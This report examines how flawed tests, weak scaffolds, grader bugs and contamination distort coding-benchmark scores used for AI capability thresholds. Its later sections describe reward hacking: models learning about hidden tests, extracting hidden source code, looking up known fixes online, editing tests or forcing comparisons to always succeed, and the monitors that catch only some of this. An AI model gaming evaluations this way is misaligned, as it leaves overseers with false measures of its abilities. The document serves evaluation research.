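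A rough calculation shows how these differences can reduce the count. Suppose 40% of rejected patches belong to tasks with flawed tests, a third of those patches are correct, and maintainers would accept half of the correct ones. Maintainers would then accept 6.7% of all rejected patches, which is well within METR's interval.

The sample is weak evidence in any case. METR took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than selecting them at random, and its maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The confidence interval accounts for chance in a small sample but not for a skewed choice of patches. METR's result is a good reason not to assume that most rejected patches are acceptable, but it cannot show that the tests are fair.

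Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure the errors on patches directly. They collected 2,186 failed patches for the flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. All had passed the regression tests and failed only the tests for the requested change. An AI model then loosened the requirements that the task descriptions had left open, and 61% of the patches passed when the researchers graded them again.

Some of those patches were probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more solutions through. When the researchers had the AI model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. The researchers inspected a few from each task, and in four of the five, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% therefore overestimates how many patches were correct, though looser grading alone is unlikely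 to explain the whole difference between 61% and 29%. Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks, out of 500, to each submission's score, which Aggarwal and Hu rightly call an upper bound.

The strength of the models may also help explain why METR's figure is so much lower. Imagine a test of 100 tasks, of which 16 reject every correct solution:

| Model's true ability | Reported score | Failed tasks | Failures that are really correct solutions |
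|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 50% of tasks | 42 | 58 | 8 (14%) |
| Solves 95% of tasks | About 80 | About 20 | About 15 (75%) |

The tests are equally flawed for both models, but the stronger one makes few mistakes of its own, so most of its recorded failures are false. False failures also lower its score by about 15 points, compared with 8 for the weaker model. METR's study covered models from mid-2024 to late 2025, while Aggarwal and Hu used only the highest-scoring submissions. A rate of false failures measured on an old model may not hold for a new one. As models improve, the tests understate their ability by more, and a missed crossing also becomes more likely.

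### Weak agent software

A weak scaffold can lower a model's score by more than flawed tests do. GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the scaffold. That gap is about twice the largest gain that Aggarwal and Hu found from loosening the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

Later models' scores also depended on their scaffolds. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another, while Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models often failed to operate Epoch AI's tools, and those runs counted as failures. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on how much text a model could process, and the scores of the models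 it retested rose significantly.

The instructions in a scaffold can also affect whether the tests reject a correct solution. Epoch AI tells models not to change the existing tests, because a model might otherwise rename a function throughout the project and update the tests to match. That could be good programming, but the solution would fail because the hidden tests still use the old name.

A model can perform better with an outside scaffold than with its developer's own product. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex. The comparison was imperfect because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR also gave the model a much larger text allowance than it seemed to need, and saw only modest gains beyond about a sixth of it. A better scaffold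 could still exist, but checks like these make it less likely that a low score is due to the setup.

### Reading the failed runs

Evaluators can look for both problems by reading the record of each failed run. METR (2024) describes how to do this in its guidelines on drawing out a model's full abilities. It calls failures "spurious" if they have little to do with the model's underlying ability and are easy to fix. These include all bugs, such as a scoring error, a crashed environment, a missing file or an incorrect time limit. They also include some of the model's habits, such as giving up with most of its budget unused. The evaluator can fix the fault and run the task again, correct it by hand and continue, or count the run as a success.

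Failures with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still count toward the score once the evaluator has made a good-faith effort to reduce them on practice tasks. METR wants the evaluator to read every run that fell short of the best possible result and explain in writing why the model failed, so that an outsider can check the evaluator's decisions. METR offered these rules as informed guesses and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation.

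METR later read many failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as it had done for GPT-5. Some failures were genuine, but others occurred because the task had ambiguous instructions or required something the model's setup didn't allow. METR identified seven problematic tasks out of about 170. Leaving them out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a 28% increase. The new figure was well inside the original confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR did not change its conclusion that the risk was low. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

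Broken tasks had a larger effect near the top of METR's scale. To see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR combined the best result from any model on each task into a single hypothetical model. Its horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic ones. METR warns that this method exaggerates ability because it collects lucky runs, and may include some in which a model cheated. But the horizon grew by more than half, which suggests that a few broken tasks could hide a good deal of ability in a much stronger model.

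METR describes its check as "a highly biased procedure" because it investigated only failures. A reviewer who reads only failed runs can find correct solutions that the tests rejected, but will miss wrong solutions that they accepted. If the tests wrongly reject ten solutions and wrongly accept ten others, the original score is right, and correcting only the false failures makes the score ten tasks too high. An evaluator trying to rule out a threshold may tolerate an inflated score because it leads to more caution. Comparisons between models are fair only if the evaluator treats each model the same way, as METR did when it recalculated GPT-5's horizon.

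The evaluator may also have an interest in the outcome. In its guidelines, METR says that researchers should not exclude or repeat runs in order to lower a score, and that a significantly lower score after such changes is evidence of gaming. This rule is sensible for safety tests, where a developer benefits if its model looks less capable, but would be a poor one for product announcements, where the developer benefits from a high score.

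AI models can now do much of the work of reading failed runs. Dan and colleagues ran two models, each with two scaffolds, on every SWE-Bench Pro task. For each failed run, another AI model read the record, the patch, the tests and the grader's output, and decided whether the failure was due to the model or the task. In one task, the instructions led two of the four setups to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". This review flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which a separate audit had missed. That audit compared the instructions with the tests and reference patches without running anything. Human engineers then checked every flag from both audits and rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks.

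After Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the defective tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. Its own failures had helped them decide which tasks to change, so its score may be slightly too high. But Kimi K3, which they had not used in the audit, scored 97.5%. Most of the failures that had made SWE-Bench Pro look unsolved were evidently not due to a lack of ability. Opus 5 now fails only about four tasks, far too few for a developer to use this test to argue that the model is below any threshold.

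## Finding wrong solutions that the tests accept

To find false passes, evaluators have to apply a harder check to solutions that already passed. How many they find depends heavily on which check they choose.

### Why tests for one fix accept others

SWE-bench's tests check that the programmers' own fix works, usually on the case the user reported, so a different change to the code can pass the tests and still be wrong.

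*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from the SymPy library. A user turned off automatic simplification and tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2. SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because its check for them wrongly flagged every number when simplification was off. The project's programmers corrected the check, but an AI tool called CodeStory made SymPy skip it whenever simplification was off. With CodeStory's change, the user's point works and the tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates when simplification is off.

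SWE-bench's grader also skips many of the project's existing tests. It runs only the test files that the programmers changed along with their fix. The pass-to-pass tests come from those same files, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still get credit.

### Running the project's full test suite

The simplest remedy is to run every test in the project. Wang and colleagues did this for 877 patches, written by three AI tools, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. They ignored tests of code formatting. They reran each test that exposed a problem 20 times on the reference patch, to exclude tests that give inconsistent results.

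They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. Without these patches, the three tools' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the 68 was supposed to make the web framework Django handle session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed another that used Django's existing function for decoding that format, apparently because the patch was incompatible with the function.

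These 68 are among the best-supported findings of false passes, because the patches broke behaviour that the project's own programmers had written tests for. The check needs little beyond computing time, but it can only catch damage to behaviour that existing tests cover.

### Comparing a solution with the reference patch

Wang and colleagues built a program called PatchDiff, which gives an AI model both the reference patch and the patch under review and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It focuses on functions that the project's existing tests call directly, since programmers usually have definite expectations about those. PatchDiff then runs each new test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

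PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full test suite had caught only 45 of these 260, but it had also caught 23 patches for which PatchDiff found no difference. An evaluator who used only one of the two checks would have missed problems that the other found.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch may still be correct, because the task description can leave a choice open. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

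Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six solved it only for some inputs. For example, a scikit-learn user reported that a function crashed when a certain setting was a fraction between 0 and 1, and the patch still caused an error for some fractions. Three patches contained harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and two had plain coding mistakes in lines that the original tests never ran. The full test suite would have caught 11 of the 22.

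The undecided patches mostly reflect gaps in the task descriptions. In one task, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file. The AI tool's patch discarded a link to the figure's drawing surface before saving and left that link empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such problems. The programmers' patch kept the drawing surface available after loading. The user did not say whether a reloaded figure needed the drawing surface.

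From the 22 wrong patches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. They applied the share of wrong patches in their sample to all 260 patches, then added the 23 that only the full test suite had caught. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right, and it would rise to about 31% if they were all wrong. Neither figure allows for errors in the 594 patches that passed both checks, so 11% is closer to a lower bound than to a middle estimate. However, it rests on a small sample and on the judgement of researchers who do not maintain the software.

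PatchDiff also needs a trusted solution for comparison. Benchmarks made from past repairs have one, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, nobody has a reference patch for an issue that is still open. Evaluators would face the same problem with any research task they had not solved themselves.

### Writing new tests and reading the results correctly

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to the benchmark, so that the same tests could also grade later solutions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the issue, the project's code and the old tests, and had it choose where a new test belonged and write it. If the reference patch and an AI-written patch got different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined both patches and the test. The model fees averaged $1.60 per task.

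One new test exposed an error in a patch for Seaborn, another plotting library. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The old test deleted the x and y values from the same rows. The patch, written by an agent from IBM, removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the old test but failed when only an x value was missing.

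Yu and colleagues found tests that, like this one, checked too little in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on the 26 Verified tasks (15.7%) and 170 of the 599 that had passed on the 23 Lite tasks (28.4%).

Other patches had passed because the grader parsed the test results incorrectly. The grader identifies which tests passed by searching a text log for their names. In one Django task, a test's entry in the log ran over two lines, and the grader recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such mistakes affected the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in each benchmark. When Yu and colleagues corrected the program that reads the logs, 79 passes on Verified and 64 on Lite turned out to be failures. Evaluators should check for this kind of fault early,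 because finding it requires no judgement about what a correct solution would do.

Weak tests and misread logs together caused 345 incorrect patches to pass, 169 on Verified and 176 on Lite. The two benchmarks share some tasks, so the total may include some patches twice. Correcting the verdicts changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite.

The scores changed much less than the ranks. The 169 wrong patches averaged fewer than four for each of the 45 agents, or about 0.75 percentage points on a test of 500 tasks. The leading agent lost seven patches and fell from 55% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent. A correction of that size can change the order of a crowded leaderboard, but would rarely move a score across a pass mark.

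New tests can also be wrong. An AI model that sees the reference patch may write tests that require incidental details of that patch, and SWE-ABS found this problem in some of its own tests.

### Asking the maintainers

Expert reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but they often disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 (62%).

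In METR's larger maintainer study, published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to software they knew well, covering 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, much as they would in their normal work. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They could not run the project's automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed a grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

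The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR treated that rate as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7.

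Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. These figures depend on METR's assumption that the grader rejected no acceptable patches.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment. With only 47 human fixes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. METR did not include this uncertainty, which alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones.

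The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the larger gap for pytest could be due to weaker tests, worse patches or a stricter reviewer.

### Unwanted code and wrong code

The 24.2 points reflect more than false passes. The maintainers recorded their main reason for each rejection. Patches that did not solve the issue, had bugs, or broke other code are false passes. But the maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, and a patch that works but is badly written is still a correct solution.

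The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its patches that passed the grader. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the grader failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models. Ranking models by acceptance rate therefore partly ranks them by code quality.

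METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. Counting every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly ready. The remaining patches needed more work, though not necessarily because they malfunctioned.

For a threshold about automating AI research, functional failures matter most. A model that writes faulty training code will produce misleading experiments, but badly formatted code can still train the next model. Code quality matters somewhat at OpenAI's High level, where the model is compared to a capable engineering assistant, because colleagues lose time on code that is hard to read. It matters less at the Critical level, where no person may need to read the code, unless poor quality also slows down the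 models that build on it. An evaluator should therefore subtract functional failures from the score and report quality separately.

Even the functional failures may make a model look less capable than it is. Each model in the study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, and thinks that better prompting and other ways of drawing out those abilities could resolve many of the remaining problems.

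This caveat is particularly important in decisions about dangerous capability, because the developer needs to know what a model could do in a good working setup. That setup would normally include the project's full test suite, so a model could run it, see failures like the 68 that Wang and colleagues found, and try again. A developer who took 24 points off a model's score and then declared the model below a threshold would risk missing a crossing.

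The choice of standard also has a large effect on time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the grader, but only 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. These figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks. According to Epoch AI, the people who screened the benchmark's 500 tasks estimated that only three would take an experienced engineer more than four hours. Still, anyone basing a red line on the time horizon would have to specify which standard defines success.

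It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' on the adjusted scale, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Why the estimates differ

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tested smaller repairs, found far fewer false passes. Researchers inserted bugs into working programs and asked models to fix them. They then submitted 216 of the patches to LeetCode, a programming site with a fuller set of hidden tests. These patches, all for programming-contest problems, had passed the available tests but differed from the original programs. LeetCode rejected four (1.9%). Experts separately examined 100 passing patches and found no errors, which is still compatible with a true error rate of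 about 3%.

The researchers suggest that the rate is low because the models started from nearly correct programs, which left little room for new errors. Consistent with this, the four rejected patches contained more unnecessary changes than the accepted ones. The researchers cite a rate of 6.5% for models that complete contest programs instead of repairing them. The source of the tests probably matters too, since contest organisers design theirs to catch wrong answers, whereas SWE-bench's tests confirm a fix that somebody has already made.

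| Check | Passing solutions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full test suite (Wang and colleagues) | 877 patches from three tools | 7.8% wrong |
| Full test suite, comparison with the reference patch and inspection (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 patches | About 11% wrong, or 31% if all undecided patches are wrong |
| New tests (Yu and colleagues) | 584 patches for 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | 15.7% wrong |
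| Maintainers' review (METR) | Patches from five models for 95 issues | About 60% not accepted, compared with 32% of human fixes |
| Hidden contest tests (*Precise Debugging Benchmark*) | 216 small repairs that differed from the original program | 1.9% wrong |

Averaging these results would be meaningless. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* does not pool such rates because the studies examined different sets of patches and defined errors differently. The 15.7% figure is high because it covers only tasks where the researchers had already found a weak test, and METR's figure is high because it includes matters of style. The result for small repairs is weak evidence about repository-level benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, which is known to have low-coverage tests.

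The two studies of SWE-bench Verified also differed in how thoroughly they searched. Running the full test suite removed about 23 patches per tool, while Yu and colleagues removed fewer than four per agent. They added effective tests to only 26 tasks, and their method works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved, 81.6% of the benchmark. Their total includes only the wrong patches they could find, so the true number could be higher.

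All the percentages in the table are shares of the solutions that passed, so they also depend on the model's strength. A stronger model has fewer wrong solutions that could pass. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 54 correctly, and the tests accept 6 of its 46 wrong solutions. Then 6 of its 60 passes, or 10%, are false. If a stronger model solves 90 correctly and the tests accept the same proportion of its 10 wrong solutions, only about 1.4% of its passes are false.

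That drop is not guaranteed, because a strong model's remaining mistakes may be subtler and more likely to pass the tests. An evaluator should therefore check a random sample of the new model's own passes. If all 60 passes in a sample are correct, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the model's passes are false.

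## Scoring runs in which the model cheated or remembered the answer

A model can submit working code and still not deserve a pass if it found the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look or remembered it from training. Stricter tests won't catch this, because the submitted code is often the same fix the programmers wrote. The evaluator has to decide how much credit to give, and can't do that from the code alone.

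### Success, failure or no result

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and passes six by cheating. The evaluator can score those six runs in three ways:

| Treatment of the six runs | Score | What the evaluator assumes |
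|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | The model could have solved all six honestly |
| Count them as failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | The model could have solved none of them honestly |
| Drop them | 2 of 4 (50%) | The model would have done as well on these six as on the other four |

The model may have cheated because it could not do the work, or because cheating was quicker. If it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the 20% score from counting those runs as failures is about right, and dropping them overstates its ability because mostly easier tasks remain. If it takes every shortcut it finds, the 20% score may leave out most of what it can do.

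METR normally counts a run as a failure once its staff have confirmed that the model unambiguously cheated. This is reasonable for measuring how much useful work the model does now, since a research assistant that fakes results is worse than none. It is riskier for a developer who wants to rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model that cheated might be able to solve the task honestly with different instructions or further training. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Finding a hidden answer also takes some skill at probing computer systems, which is relevant to a cyber threshold even if it should earn no credit for software engineering.

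### How a few runs can move the time horizon

The choice matters a great deal for METR's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, which can be written as

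P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%.

Because H comes from the whole curve, it can be longer than any task in the suite. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 50% at 16-hour tasks. A curve through these two points gives an H of 16 hours. If the model instead succeeds in 75% of attempts at the 16-hour tasks, the curve is flatter and H is 256 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. With six attempts at each of those five, the difference between 50% and 75% is seven or eight runs. This example is illustrative, because METR's curve must also fit the shorter tasks. However, METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this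 suite.

METR's measurements were already imprecise before cheating became a serious problem. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

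In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in all three ways. It had earlier scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two of them:

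| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 2 hours 45 minutes | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Dropped | No figure given | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | About 3 hours 48 minutes | Over 270 hours |

Whether cheating counted as success or failure hardly mattered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Even when METR counted successful cheating as legitimate and also removed the seven broken tasks, the time horizon was only about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR considered far from concerning. A much weaker source, an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, reports that a later model, GPT-5.4, had a horizon of 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success.

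For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, it would have come close to the proposed red line of a two-month horizon (about 350 hours at 40 hours a week) and might have crossed it. A regulator who adopted that red line without a rule for scoring cheating would not know whether to order a halt.

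METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on which runs METR classed as cheating and how it counted them. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours was far outside the range the tasks can measure.

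METR nevertheless concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

That conclusion is plausible, partly because the Critical level is so demanding, but the evidence for it is weaker than a good measurement would have been. Cheating may have inflated the other benchmark scores too. A past trend is also least informative about a model that breaks it, which is the kind of model a threshold evaluation most needs to catch. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal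 oversight.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released an updated time horizon in November 2026 with tasks that take people far longer. Having more long tasks should make the horizon depend less on a handful of runs, but METR must still decide how to score cheating.

### Cheating that nobody detects

Even the strictest of the three treatments depends on the evaluator detecting the cheating. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success, so the true figure for what GPT-5.6 Sol could do honestly could be below 11.3 hours.

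METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The monitor it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. That figure excludes any cheating nobody found, and it may not hold for a new model, which may cheat in unfamiliar ways.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two ways of finding cheating in the same set of runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: using an AI monitor and looking for unusually high scores. Of the five cases found, two were caught by both methods, two by the monitor alone, and one by the search for high scores alone. Searching for high scores doesn't work on tasks that a model can only pass or fail, which include many of those in METR's suite.

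None of these checks would catch a model that deliberately underperformed. METR found no sign of this in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, but it acknowledged that its evidence was weak.

### Fixes that the model looked up

An evaluator can block the shortcut and rerun the task instead of choosing a score for the cheating run. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, did this for SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. The original fixes are public, so a model with internet access can search for them.

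In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an AI agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent saw the task and the full record of each run, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model had found the programmers' change or the repaired file on the web. In 9% of all runs, it had found the fix in the project history that came with the task.

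Cursor then removed the history until grading and blocked network access, apart from a list of sites that supply software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited runs are the ones behind the original score, it is possible to compare the three treatments with what happened when the shortcut was mostly gone:

| Treatment of passes that used a retrieved fix | Score |
|---|---|
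| Count them as successes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | About 32% |
| Drop them | About 71% |
| Run all tasks again with the sources closed | 73.0% |

Counting the looked-up passes as failures would have understated the model's ability by more than half. The model could solve most of those tasks without the answer, but had no need to while the answer was available. Dropping those passes gives a score close to the new result, perhaps by luck. Also dropping the failed runs in which the model had retrieved a fix would have given a score between 75% and 95%, depending on how many runs used both sources.

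The new score of 73.0% could still be too high, because a package site may offer a later release of the same software that includes the fix, and the model may remember fixes from training. It could also be too low, because the block cut off documentation that a programmer would normally read. Jain gives no error rate for the AI auditor.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, since its own model, Composer 2.5, competes with Claude and the same post recommends Cursor's private benchmark. However, Composer 2.5's score fell the most when Cursor closed the sources, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and a company trying only to discredit a rival would be unlikely to publish that. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety took similar precautions in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, hiding the project history and blocking GitHub's sites. It warned that more powerful models might find other ways around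 the test.

Looking up fixes also exaggerated the progress from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 were both run at their highest effort setting. Opus 4.8 led by 14.8 points in the ordinary setup, but by only 6.0 with the sources closed. A developer who extrapolated from the ordinary scores would expect the next model to approach a threshold much sooner than the evidence warrants. Cursor found that OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps between the two setups, and that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. A correction measured on one model or prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

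### Answers remembered from training

Blocking a model's internet access does not prevent contamination, which happens when a model has seen a task or its solution during training. Many developers train their models on public code like the projects in SWE-bench.

OpenAI found one example in a Django task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The task was one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

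To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task, including the reference patch, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited wording from the description and the exact change in the reference patch. The models had therefore memorised some of the material, but OpenAI gives examples without a rate, and the test does not measure how often models use what they memorised in an ordinary run. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

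Memory helps a model especially when a test is overly strict, because it can give the model a required name that the description leaves out. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests like this. A model that has never seen the tasks and can correctly solve 90% of them passes 72 of the fair tasks and none of the strict ones. A weaker model that can solve only 80% but remembers every required name passes 64 of the fair tasks and 16 of the strict ones, so it gets a higher score of 80.

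In this example, the weaker model's score of 80 happens to equal its true ability, because memory has cancelled out the false failures. If it also remembered whole fixes for problems it could not solve, its score would be too high. An evaluator who fails every run that used a remembered detail would bring back the false failures, since the model may have been able to write a correct fix under a different name.

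### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Developers have reported scores well above 90% on SWE-bench Verified since OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which found flaws in roughly 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%. A model that scores 93% has passed 465 tasks, including at least 47 of the 82.

A model that passes a flawed task may have remembered the answer, but some of these tasks are merely difficult. In about 26 of them, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. A thorough model might provide that behaviour anyway, for example by studying the function in sympy 18199 closely enough to notice its two unmentioned faults. About seven others have miscellaneous problems. A model that solved all 33, along with every sound task, would score 90.2% without remembering any answers.

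To reach 93%, the model would also have to pass 14 of the roughly 49 tasks whose tests require a particular implementation. It could pass some of those by guessing. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think to create the function get_annotation, which the pylint task never names. Brand and Denain's lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is flawed, would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, so OpenAI's reviewers may have called some fair tasks unfair, which would partly explain the high scores. Models with access to the web or the project's history could also have looked up fixes, as Opus 4.8 did on SWE-Bench Pro.

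A score above 90% therefore doesn't prove contamination. The passes on those 49 tasks deserve the closest reading, and a model that consistently supplies names it could not have inferred has almost certainly seen the answers. If the evaluator can't tell guessing from memory, the high score remains weak evidence that the model has crossed a threshold, because it is a poor guide to how the model would perform on tasks whose solutions nobody has published.

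### Deliberately impossible tasks

A task that no honest model can pass is useful for detecting cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, a function has to count certain numbers within a range. The correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The model is told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass means it broke the rules.

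ImpossibleBench used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a second answer that conflicted with the first. It then discarded any SWE-bench task in which the reference patch or an empty patch passed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. It passed 54% of those with two conflicting answers, even though the researchers had chosen instructions that discouraged cheating. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests, some wrote code that recognised the test's input, and some changed how the program compared two values so that they always counted as equal.

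These rates don't measure how much of a model's ordinary score comes from cheating, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution and these impossible ones had none. The models could also read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, while SWE-bench normally keeps its tests hidden. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, although the models also did worse on the original tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol managed to learn about hidden tests, which suggests that hiding them may work less well against stronger models.

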